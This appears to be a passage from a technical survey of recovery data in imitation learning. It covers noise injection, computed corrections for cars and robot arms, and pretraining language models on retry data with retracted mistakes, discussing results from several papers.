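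Their second rule, to keep some demonstrations free of noise, addresses a less obvious problem. In a system where x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), an expert who plays u = −x and starts at a distance of 1 from the origin reaches it in one step and stays there. With noise, the expert's action still cancels the whole state, but the new noise moves the system away again, so every later recorded state is just the latest noise vector.

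In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random vectors of this kind have about the same length, so the recordings form a shell around the origin with almost nothing inside. A learner can match the expert perfectly on the shell and still be wrong at the centre, where the noiseless expert operates.

Smoothness limits how wrong the learner can be, because its action can't change too abruptly between the shell and the centre. If S is the largest curvature allowed, the mistake at the centre can be about Sσ², and the trajectory error is at least a constant times S²σ⁴. Additional noisy demonstrations won't help until one lands near the centre, but a single clean demonstration would reveal the mistake.

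Without clean demonstrations, a designer would have to keep the noise very small to limit this error, which makes the slope harder to learn. Mixing in clean data removes this tradeoff and allows stronger noise. The experiments support mixing less strongly than they support the rule about labels. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of clean demonstrations from 0 to 100% on HalfCheetah with σ = 0.5. A mixture helped, but once there were enough noisy demonstrations, the share made only a small difference.

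### The disagreement with DART

Zhang and colleagues argue, against Laskey and colleagues, that isotropic noise is enough and that DART's rounds of adjustment are unnecessary in theory. Isotropic noise performed poorly in the DART experiments.

The experiments used HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. Half the demonstrations were clean. DAgger and DART received the same total number of demonstrations, divided into five rounds. Each setting produced five separately trained policies, evaluated on 100 runs.

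On HalfCheetah, strong enough plain noise performed about as well as the iterative methods, and larger noise levels did better than very small ones. On Humanoid, DAgger and DART could perform worse than plain noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger putting poor early policies in control and DART shaping its noise too aggressively, but they did not test these explanations separately.

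The two groups used very different amounts of isotropic noise:

| | DART experiments (2017) | Plain-noise experiments (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance on HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Total variance on Humanoid | 17 | 0.0025 to 0.0625 |
| Choice of noise level | One fixed level | Several levels compared |
| Training data | 50 situation-action pairs per demonstration | Demonstrations of up to 300 steps |
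| Result of isotropic noise | Poor and sometimes unsafe | As good as the iterative methods, or better |

On Humanoid, even the strongest noise in the later experiments had less than 1/250 of the total variance that Laskey and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the experts and simulator versions differed, but a gap this large could easily explain the opposite results. This explanation also fits the appendix to the DART paper, where the amount of noise mattered more than its shape.

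DART still offers a practical way to find the right amount of noise, which the theorem does not. The theorem's upper limit depends on properties of the system that are usually unknown. Zhang and colleagues tried several noise levels, each of which requires its own recordings. This is easy when the expert is a program, but a person might have to provide more demonstrations than DART would need. For Humanoid, they also used a quicker rule. Because a fall ends the recording, they set the upper limit at the noise level where the demonstrations still contained 80% of the maximum possible number of steps.

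Adaptive noise may also have an advantage if the best noise level changes during training. The best level did change for Wang and Kantor, although their data already contained recoveries from the policy's own errors. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much more repeated rounds can help.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem assumes that the system and the expert's actions change smoothly. Contact breaks this assumption, since a gripper a millimetre from a cup has no effect on it, but one that touches it may knock it over. Zhang and colleagues note that some common controllers are not smooth either. Noise can evidently still help in systems that the proof doesn't strictly cover, such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which both strike the ground as they move.

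The expert must also be able to recover from the pushes, so the noise for Humanoid needed an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

Finally, the proof requires a Markovian expert, meaning one whose action depends only on the current state. People aren't Markovian, because they pause, remember what they have tried, and follow plans that the robot's cameras can't see. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested noise with a scripted expert that imitated these habits. The expert had to pick up a simulated table leg, insert it into the table top and screw it in. It sometimes waited for a hidden number of steps or repeated its alignment movements.

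The policies predicted 15 actions at a time, a practice called action chunking, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. The researchers varied the noise level and kept 60% to 90% of the demonstrations clean. Moderate settings raised the success rate both for policies that took a new observation after every action and for those that carried out 8 or more actions between observations. The success rate fell when the noise was too weak or too strong, or when too few demonstrations were clean.

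Zeng and colleagues give several reasons for caution about these results. The robot's velocity normally shows which way the expert means to move, but under noise it also reflects the random pushes. They therefore removed velocity from the policy's input and limited that input to one moment at a time. The script also tracked which stage of the task it had reached. If a push moved the arm back across the boundary between two stages, the script continued with the later stage, so similar positions could receive different labels.

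The third problem would affect any policy that predicts actions in chunks. In the lane example, a car at 0.1 would normally receive the commands −0.1 and then −0.05. If noise adds 0.04 to the first action, the car reaches 0.09 instead of 0.05, and the expert's second command is −0.09. A policy that has to choose both commands from the starting position can't predict the noise, so the second label looks random. Clean labels keep the noise out of the first command, but later commands in the chunk still depend on it. Zhang and colleagues also noticed this conflict between noise and long chunks.

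Further experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest a limit to what any recovery data can achieve. They tested whether compounding error explains why policies often do better when they carry out several actions between observations. With 100 demonstrations from a Markovian expert, compounding error played a significant part. With 200 or more demonstrations, it mattered much less than the expert's hidden habits. Three rounds of 40 expert corrections fixed basic failures such as missed insertions, but policies trained on the expert with hidden habits still got stuck repeating the alignment movements. The corrections came from the same expert, and a policy with a short memory couldn't learn from them when to stop aligning.

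### Why text is different

None of this carries over directly to language models. Robot actions are continuous, and *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) adds that these actions are much less diverse than text and that success depends on stable, precise control. A language model picks from a fixed list of tokens, so it can match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning depends on this.

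Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the set of policies the learner can choose from contains the expert's. Let N be the number of policies in that set, n the number of demonstrations, and R the largest total reward for a whole task. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner trained with the logarithmic loss falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2N/δ) / n.

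The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the length, which is still better than the quadratic growth in the older analysis. Keeping the bound independent of length also requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learned a separate policy for each step, N would grow with the length.

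The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a trajectory. Until they first disagree, they make the same choices and visit the same situations, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. This removes covariate shift from the calculation, because a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere in an expert trajectory will also rarely leave the expert's path when it is in control.

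With continuous actions, the argument gives no useful bound. If the expert steers 5 degrees and the learner steers 5.001, that counts as a disagreement, and this happens at almost every step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can get within 1/n of a continuous function and still have no chance of matching it exactly. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

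The contrast is between guarantees, and particular tasks can behave differently. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with continuous controls, its shortfall as a share of the total reward did not increase with the length of the task. However, their guarantee weakens when the expert chooses randomly among several good actions, as human writers do. In general, the shortfall then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. A language model may also be unable to match its expert exactly, in which case it keeps making errors however much data it has.

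Language models may therefore still need to learn recovery, but the case for noise doesn't carry over to them. In the lane example, seeing the expert steer back from 0.1 also teaches the learner what to do at 0.05, because the right action changes smoothly with the distance. Text has no comparable notion of a small deviation. Learning to correct one wrong digit in a sum does little to help a model correct a different error elsewhere, unless it learns a general way of checking its work.

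## Displaced states and staged failures with computed corrections

In physical tasks, a deviation has a size and a direction, which is often enough to compute the way back. If a car is half a metre too far left, for example, geometry gives the angle at which it must steer right. Several methods therefore have the expert perform the task normally, and a program adds the error and its correction afterwards. The expert doesn't have to counteract noise while demonstrating, and the data can include errors that would be too dangerous to provoke on a real machine. But the computed correction is a prediction, so its accuracy depends on the geometry, model or simulator used to compute it.

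### Moving a car after the drive

An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 simulated images that showed roads from many positions. The label for each image was the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead, so the data already included examples of recovery. But the van often drove poorly because the simulated roads differed from real ones. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that was trained on gently curving simulated roads and could not handle a sharp bend.

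Training on a person's driving solved that problem but created another. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the network saw no examples of recovering from errors. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau described a remedy that edited the camera images. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The label for each new image was the steering that would take the displaced van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

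If that point is L metres ahead of the van and y metres to one side, the arc that reaches it has curvature

κ = 2y / (L² + y²).

For a van displaced by 0.5 metres but still facing along the road, with L = 7, this gives about 0.02, a gentle turn with a radius of 49 metres.

After five minutes of training, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau reported no test without the extra images.

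In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo reported that plain behaviour cloning could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples. They therefore moved the car sideways partway along some recorded paths, fitted a smooth path back to the original route, and used that path as the new label. Their model took the output of a perception system as input instead of raw camera images, so they could move the car without redrawing a photograph.

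They also added training losses that penalised undesirable events and encouraged progress. Careful drivers rarely cause such events, so the displaced examples supplied cases where the penalties applied. Their ablation experiments, which tested each change's contribution, indicated that both the perturbations and the extra losses mattered.

With camera images, the new view has to look right as well. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) first estimated the distance to everything in the image and redrew the scene from a new position. The redrawn images had flaws that grew with the displacement, such as wrong reflections at night. The policy learned to predict the right action from these flaws, which does not work on a real road because the camera image still looks normal after the car has drifted. The redrawn scene was also static, so a neighbouring driver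 would not react if the car swerved towards them.

Their second simulator was a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's positions. The policy drives inside it and reaches bad states through its own actions, much as it would under DAgger. A second output of the world model, called the plan model, replaces the human expert. It receives a one-second stretch of the real recording from several seconds later and predicts a path that ends there. A model of the vehicle converts the path into steering and acceleration, which become the corrective labels. The policy receives only the last two seconds, so it has to learn to return to the lane without the future recording.

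Without information about the future, the plan model did not tend to return from a bad position. The drifting car that Wu and colleagues described ran a policy trained without such corrections. Goff and colleagues trained policies in their simulators and deployed them in a real driver-assistance system.

The world model also compounds its own errors, because each image it generates becomes part of the input for the next. To reduce this, Goff and colleagues again corrupted the demonstrations. In 30% of the training samples, they added noise to the past images and trained the model to predict only the next one. They found this essential. The simulation was still inexact, and when they forced the car half a metre to either side, the generated images showed a smaller displacement than commanded.

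### Corrections computed from existing demonstrations

A robot arm has no lane to return to, but it can return to the path of a demonstration. The method in *CCIL* (2023), short for Continuity-based Corrective Imitation Learning, looks for nearby states from which a single action leads back to a state the expert visited:

1. Fit a model, f, that predicts how much the state changes after an action. Encourage it to be locally continuous, so that similar states and actions have similar effects.
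2. For an expert state s*, choose an action a and solve s + f(s, a) = s* for the starting state s.
3. Discard the result if the model's error is likely to be too large there, and otherwise add the pair (s, a) to the demonstrations.

Behaviour cloning then proceeds as usual. In the lane example from the previous section, where x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), suppose the expert's car is at 0 and the chosen action is −0.15. Solving 1.5x − 0.15 = 0 gives x = 0.1, so steering −0.15 from 0.1 returns the car to the middle of the lane.

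The program has to learn the multiplier of 1.5 from the same flawless demonstrations, so it is subject to the lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for all algorithms that learn from undisturbed demonstrations alone. The program can work only where the demonstrations contain enough information about how the system responds. Continuity also fails when objects come into contact.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, avoid modelling the robot's response. Their method, PARS (Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision), applies to policies that predict a sequence of 20 actions, covering one second of movement. During training, a program adds random noise to the robot's sensed joint positions and gripper state, but leaves the description of its surroundings unchanged. The policy then has to match the demonstration only in the last 10 steps of its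 prediction. The loss is

L = ℓ(all 20 steps from the true position) + λ · ℓ(steps 11 to 20 from the perturbed position),

where ℓ measures the difference from the demonstration and λ sets the weight of the second part. The policy is free to choose the first 10 steps after a perturbation, which gives it room to make a correction.

Ordinary input noise also perturbs the sensed position, but keeps the original target for all 20 steps. Suppose a joint starts at 0.50 radians, the demonstration turns it by 0.01 at each step, and the noise makes it appear to be at 0.55. If the target is a list of movements, the policy learns to turn the joint by 0.01 whatever the sensor reads, so a joint that really is 0.05 off will stay that far off. If the target is a list of positions, the policy has to remove nearly the whole error in the first twentieth of a second.

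With PARS, the first position that counts is 0.61, at step 11. The joint can reach it from 0.55 at a little over half its usual speed, and then continues along the demonstrated path. Park and Lee found that ordinary noise produced more fast and abrupt movements than PARS in most of the policies they tested.

They compared the methods on 51 tasks from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. The table shows average success rates for six kinds of policy.

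| Policy | No perturbation | Noise with the full target | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT (transformer with a random component) | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Diffusion with filtering of unusual actions | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

The gains over unperturbed training are probably somewhat inflated, because the PARS column uses the best noise setting for each task. With 50 attempts per task, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so picking the best of several settings could raise the average even if none of them helped. The comparison with ordinary noise is fairer, because Park and Lee also chose those settings task by task, and PARS was ahead by 3.5 to 14.9 points.

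They also checked whether the policies moved back towards the demonstrations. They collected situations in which the unperturbed policies had strayed furthest, then had every policy predict its next 20 actions from there. With PARS, the first four policies in the table predicted arm positions that ended closer to the demonstrations than they started. The two diffusion policies still moved further away, though much less than without PARS, so their higher success rates may come from drifting more slowly.

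CCIL scored 1.2% on these tasks, compared with 0.5% for plain behaviour cloning that predicts one action at a time. This is weak evidence about the quality of CCIL's labels, since none of the one-action methods reached 10%.

PARS changes only the robot's sensed position. If the gripper is holding a cup, a real displacement would move the cup too, but in the perturbed data the cup stays where it was. The method is therefore better suited to teaching recovery from small errors in the arm's position than from dropping or tipping an object.

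### Staging a whole failure

In a simulator, a designer can let a failure run its course. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used the robot simulator ManiSkill, where a planning program completes each task by moving the arm through a series of poses. The researchers' software shifted the arm, rotated it or froze it for a while at one of these poses. If the task then failed, they kept the recording and looked for a correction.

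Lin and colleagues paired poses from the failed movement with poses from the correct one, because simply reversing the error could drive the gripper into the object. They left out the last three steps of the correct movement to avoid collisions, and used the difference between the two poses in each pair as the corrective label. The simulator then replayed the task, moving the arm to the faulty pose, then to the corrected one, and then through the remaining stages. They kept a correction only if the replayed task succeeded.

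This produced about 131,000 corrected failures for picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. Lin and colleagues used them, along with 56,000 examples without a failure, to train a separate model that uses images from the robot's camera. Every 10 steps, this model takes over from the main policy, checks for a failure and moves the arm if it detects one. Average success across the three tasks rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for the policy OpenVLA, from 90.7% to 98.7% for a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, and from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Each average covers 75 runs, so the gain for π0-FAST amounts to three extra successes.

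The assistant also helped with objects it had not seen in training, raising OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 53.3% to 70.7%. In one example, it freed an arm that had almost stopped moving. Some stuck arms might restart after any nudge, but Lin and colleagues did not compare the assistant's corrections with random movements.

Simulated images differ from real ones, as they did for ALVINN. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, therefore started from recordings of real robots succeeding. Their system, Dream2Fix, changes the recorded actions and uses a world model to generate a video of what would have followed. These changes can make the gripper close late, close weakly, stay open, or reach for the wrong place. The correction is computed from the change that caused the failure. If the program moved the gripper two units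 right, the label is to move it two units left.

A label computed this way is correct only if the generated video shows the intended failure. Four automatic checks screened for videos that showed no failure, contained visual distortions, contradicted the commanded movement, or implied movements unsafe for the robot. They rejected 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000 examples. The four failure types also reflect what the world model could reproduce reliably, which may not match the errors robots make most often.

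Li, Lei and colleagues trained a model to diagnose failures from video and propose corrections. On generated failures it scored 81.3% for correction accuracy, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o. On 100 recordings of a real robot it scored 47.2%, and the best competitor, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 37.4%. Training on generated failures seems to have made the model worse at recognising real ones. Its judgements of whether a real attempt had succeeded were correct 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the model before this training.

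A real robot using the proposed corrections recovered from 46% of the failures in the test recordings, compared with 36% using Gemini's corrections. For failures that OpenVLA produced, the rates were 40% and 30%. Each condition had 50 runs, so each difference is five runs.

### Matching the failures that policies produce

A staged failure is little use if the robot never gets into that situation. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured real failures before staging new ones. They ran a policy with no recovery training 100 times. Whenever a stage of the task failed, they recorded how far the gripper was from the object when it closed, or how far the object was from its target when the gripper opened. They then fitted a probability distribution to these deviations for each stage.

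A program drew new deviations from the distributions, displaced the robot or object accordingly, and let the physics play out to produce a new failure. In simulation, a planning program with access to the exact position of everything demonstrated the correction. On the real robot, people demonstrated it by remote control. Each correction ended as soon as the robot had recovered, for example by regaining a firm grip.

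To test whether the distributions mattered, Xiao and colleagues compared deviations drawn from the fitted distributions with deviations spread evenly over the same range, using the same number of corrections for each. Over five simulated tasks, π0's average success rate was 44.4% with evenly spread deviations and 56.6% with fitted ones. π0-FAST's rose from 15.8% with evenly spread deviations to 24.6% with fitted ones.

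This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' case for plain noise, which concerns small deviations in smooth systems. Picking up a shoe that has landed on its side takes a different movement from picking up one that has slid a centimetre. With only 50 corrections for each type of error, it makes sense to use them for failures that actually occur.

The fit needs a reasonable number of failures. In a further comparison, success averaged 45.0% with distributions based on 50 trial runs, 51.5% with 100 and 51.0% with 150. The fit is also approximate, because Xiao and colleagues fitted each direction of movement separately. If a gripper tends to rotate whenever it drifts left, the fitted distributions don't capture that connection, whereas DART's covariance matrix would. The failures also come from the policy before its recovery training, and the trained policy may fail differently.

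CARE's second component is a monitor that uses cameras to measure the positions of the gripper, object and target. When something looks wrong, it gives the policy a new instruction, such as to grasp the object again. Xiao and colleagues tested the two components separately on five simulated tasks. In tests without the corrections, they used an equal number of ordinary demonstrations instead.

| Training and execution | π0 | π0-FAST |
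|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no monitor | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, monitor | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrections, no monitor | 40.8% | 20.8% |
| Corrections, monitor | 54.8% | 31.6% |

For π0, corrections alone added 9.2 points and the monitor alone added 4.2, but together they added 23.2. The policy learned from the corrections how to repair a failure, and the monitor signaled when a repair was needed. A policy that has learned a correction may therefore still fail to use it at the right moment.

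On a real two-armed robot, average success over four tasks rose from 30.8% to 50.0% with π0 and from 18.8% to 31.3% with π0-FAST. Xiao and colleagues also rebuilt FailSafe on the same robot, and it reached 36.3% with π0 and 24.0% with π0-FAST. This compares whole systems, so it does not measure how much of the difference comes from the choice of failures.

Larger failures remain difficult. Xiao and colleagues built a separate test in which each attempt starts after a failure. π0 with corrective training and the monitor recovered from simple failures, such as a missed grasp, 57.2% of the time, and from more complicated ones, in which an object had tipped over or another object occupied its target, 21.2% of the time.

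### What a program cannot easily correct

Many of the hard cases involve changes to the object as well as the robot. If a gripper knocks a cup over, moving the arm back to its old position does not stand the cup up. FailSafe corrects only the robot's movement, and its replay test discards any failure that this cannot repair. This keeps bad labels out of the data, but it also excludes cases where the model should stop, ask for help or try something else, such as when the cup breaks and no corrective label would complete the original task.

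If the object can still be reached, a program can plan again from wherever the object ended up. In *ARSTAG*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2026) stage missed grasps in simulation by shifting and tilting the planned grip before the gripper closes. The failed grasp may push the object aside. A scripted expert then makes a new plan from the actual positions, and the researchers keep only this continuation for training, and only if it completes the task. Policies built on π0.5 and trained on both these and ordinary demonstrations averaged 74.6% success across seven tasks on a real robot. None of the researchers' main questions isolates the effect of the recovery demonstrations, so it is unclear how much they contributed to that success.

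Scripted planning needs an accurate simulation of the objects, which is hard to build for something like a shirt. *RaC* (Hu et al., 2025) relies on people instead. When the robot gets into trouble, a person takes control, moves it back to a state from which it was previously doing well (recovery), and then demonstrates how to continue the task (correction). The policy trains on both parts.

The return is useful because it takes the robot to a state its demonstrations already cover, so the policy doesn't need a separate way to finish the task from every possible failure. Returning without learning a correction seems to help less. On three simulated tasks, Xiao and colleagues used their monitor to send the robot back to the end of the previous stage whenever it detected a failure, and π0 then resumed. Success rose from 39.7% to 45.7%, compared with 64.0% for CARE.

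Hu and colleagues tested their method on three tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging up a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box. It achieved higher success rates than collecting additional complete demonstrations, and its success rate rose faster as they added data. It also outperformed the approach of HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail but does not have to return it to a familiar state first. However, the method needs a person to watch the robot and step in, which computed corrections were meant to avoid.

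## Pretraining language models on mistakes followed by corrections

The language-model counterpart of a staged failure is retry data, text in which a wrong step is followed immediately by a retraction and the right step. The main evidence that language models can learn from such text comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They included retry data in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Adding it only in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a pretrained model, worked much less well. Their models were small even for 2024 and solved only synthetic school mathematics problems. This let them control every error, but the results may not carry over to larger models and ordinary text.

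### Problems with one kind of mistake

The problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems about things like the number of backpacks in a school. Some quantities depend on others, so a solution has to compute each one after those it depends on. To keep the arithmetic easy, the numbers run from 0 to 22 and then wrap around, so 17 + 13 gives 7. Difficulty depends on the number of operations. In the medium set, training problems had up to 15 operations and the hardest test problems had 20 to 23. In the hard set, training problems had up to 21 and the hardest test problems had 28 to 32. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, could not solve problems with more than 10 operations.

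The most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before its inputs are known, and the retry data imitates it. Suppose each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger bags, and the number of film studios is the sum of the two. A solution with one injected error might read:

1. Define daypacks as p; so p = 17.
2. Define film studios as BACK.
3. Define messenger bags as w; so w = 13.
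4. Define film studios as f; so f = p + w = 17 + 13 = 7.

The second line is wrong because the solution has not yet reached the messenger bags. The special token BACK retracts this step before the solution computes a value, so the error can't spread to later lines.

Before each step, the program inserts a wrong quantity with probability r, called the retry rate. After each insertion, it adds another with the same probability. The average number of errors per step is therefore r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r), which is 0.25 at a retry rate of 0.2 and 1 at 0.5.

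### Detecting a mistake without correcting it

Ye and colleagues first examined models trained only on correct solutions. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the quantity just named could be computed yet. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, and it detected about 60% of the model's mistakes. The model's internal state therefore often contained signs of an error, even though its training data contained none. Their explanation is that the model has to consider many candidates before it names a quantity, but can focus on that quantity's inputs afterwards.

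They then used the probe while the model was writing. Whenever the probe flagged a step, the program deleted it and the model tried again, up to 10 times per solution. On a medium test with 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which follows several partial solutions at once and keeps the most probable, helped even less.

Replacing the probe with a perfect error detector raised accuracy much further. Missed mistakes were evidently a large part of the problem, which is consistent with the probe's 60% success rate on the model's real errors. But with a perfect detector, the model keeps guessing at a step until its guess matches an answer key, and such keys rarely exist outside synthetic problems.

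### Results with an equal training budget

Ye and colleagues next trained models from scratch on retry data. The models all used the 12-layer GPT-2 small design with a more modern way of encoding word positions. Each was trained on about 39 billion tokens for medium problems or 52 billion for hard ones. The inserted errors make solutions longer, so training on retry data covered fewer problems.

The table shows accuracy on the longest problems, with the question placed before or after the description. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

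| Retry rate | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 77.7% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 81.7% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.5, errors masked | 94.8% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

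Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating the answer. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but picking the best of four can't explain a rise from 78% to about 94%. The gains are largest on problems longer than those in training. On problems of the same length as those in training, the model without retry data already scored above 99%.

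The trained models rarely retried. At a retry rate of 0.2, a training solution with 16 steps contains four errors on average, yet the models retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem. A correct step can remain more probable than any particular wrong one even when the data contains frequent errors. At a rate of 0.5, the models retried two to four times per problem, and masking the errors reduced the number of retries.

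Masking made almost no difference to accuracy. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy at a rate of 0.2 was 96.2% without a loss mask and 96.3% with one, and at 0.5 it was 97.5% and 97.7%. Correct solutions to the longest problems contained at most about 0.01 unnecessary operations on average, so they were nearly always as short as possible apart from the retracted steps.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from recovery. At 0.3 retries per problem, retrying could account for a 14-point gain if about half of the retries corrected a solution that would otherwise have failed. But training on retry data may also help the model choose the right step the first time, because the data shows which quantities can't be computed yet. Preventing the model from generating the BACK token during the test would help separate the two effects.

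### Why light fine-tuning failed

Many developers start from a finished model and adapt it with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, so the model uses

W + AB,

where A and B are narrow matrices. In this model W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. If A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, the addition has rank 8 and only 12,288 numbers to train, about 2% as many.

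Ye and colleagues gave retry data at a rate of 0.2 to models that had trained on correct solutions. The table shows the average accuracy over all the tests.

| Training | Errors unmasked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% | – |
| Then LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Then full training of all weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

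LoRA failed even though the fine-tuning used as many tokens as pretraining on the medium problems and half as many on the hard ones, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. Full training worked, but it took as much compute as the original pretraining. Using retry data from the start, with the same doubled compute, did about equally well.

Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting and correcting errors are separate skills. A lightweight probe can detect that something is wrong, but they conjecture that correcting the mistake takes larger changes to the model's weights because the model must revise its internal computations. They therefore advise developers to add retry data during pretraining and strongly discourage teaching correction through fine-tuning.

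The experiment supports this less firmly than the advice suggests. LoRA changed only the token embeddings and two of each layer's attention matrices, which hold about a sixth of the weights in a standard GPT-2 layer. A rank of 256 allows large changes to matrices of this size, yet accuracy barely improved. Freezing the other matrices may have limited accuracy more than the low rank did, in which case applying LoRA to every matrix could work better.

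Other fine-tuning results conflict. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on injected errors failed, and they thought this was because those errors differed from the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", where a model fails to correct an error in its own answer that it can correct when a user presents it. Fine-tuning on examples of error correction removed 76% of this blind spot, and correction learned from non-mathematical examples carried over to mathematics. The fine-tuning may have made an existing ability easier to trigger. A GPT-2 model trained only on flawless solutions would not have had that ability.

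### Correct steps as fake mistakes

Real problems rarely come with a program that can generate steps guaranteed to be wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a simpler substitute that takes a quantity from later in the correct solution, inserts it too early, and then retracts it. This works without analyzing the problem, and the retraction teaches the model not to skip ahead.

At a retry rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5% with these fake mistakes and 94.9% with real ones. At 0.2, it was 95.1% with fake mistakes and 96.2% with real ones. At 0.5, accuracy with fake mistakes fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% of the model trained on error-free data.

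The likely reason is that some fake mistakes are valid steps. In the studio example, the messenger bags don't depend on the daypacks, so a solution can start with either. If the program inserts the messenger bags first and then retracts them, it teaches the model to reject a correct step. At low rates this happens too rarely to do much harm. Masking should not help, because the retraction itself is the misleading label. Accuracy at a rate of 0.5 was just as poor with a mask, at 73.1%.

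A second variant drew the fake mistake from any quantity in the problem that the solution had not yet mentioned, including quantities the solution never needed. This variant reached only 93.5% at its best rate.

### From synthetic problems to real tasks

The conditions in iGSM are favourable. All the injected errors are of one kind, the kind the model is most likely to make itself, so there is little covariate shift between them and the model's own errors. The errors are random, and the retractions are immediate and, outside the fake-mistake experiments, always justified. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites the rise from 78% to 94% as an improvement on hard math problems, but these problems are hard mainly because they are long.

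Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tried the fake-mistake method on a practical task in *RetrySQL*, turning questions into database queries. They had GPT-4o write the reasoning for 9,135 example queries, then inserted later reasoning steps too early and retracted them. They then continued pretraining OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on code, on this data.

Trained on error-free reasoning, the model answered 54.7% of the test questions correctly. The best retry rate, 0.2, raised this to 58.7%. All five rates improved accuracy, by 2.9 points on average. Retry data had reliably helped with difficult questions in iGSM, but here accuracy on the questions that the benchmark rates as challenging fell at three of the five rates.

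Raczkowska and colleagues also report that LoRA can't learn from retry data, because it reached at most 50.1%. But they compare this result with full training on error-free data and don't include a LoRA run on that data, so LoRA may be worse at learning this task even without retries.

To check whether the model had learned to correct itself, they measured its confidence in its tokens near each BACK. The model was less confident before the retraction than after, which they take as evidence that it had. But the training data alone could produce this pattern, because the fake mistakes were chosen at random from the later steps and so were harder to predict than the right steps that followed.

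Biology provides the clearest evidence that a model can benefit without recovering from many errors. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the amino acid sequence of a short protein from the output of a mass spectrometer, which weighs the protein's fragments. During training, a program replaced an amino acid with a random one or with one from later in the sequence, then added a reflection token and the right amino acid. The errors were masked from the loss so that the model wasn't trained to produce them.

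The model trained with errors in 90% of its sequences got 60% of the proteins entirely right, averaged over nine species, compared with 52% for ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on such data barely changed the result, and the model never used the reflection token.

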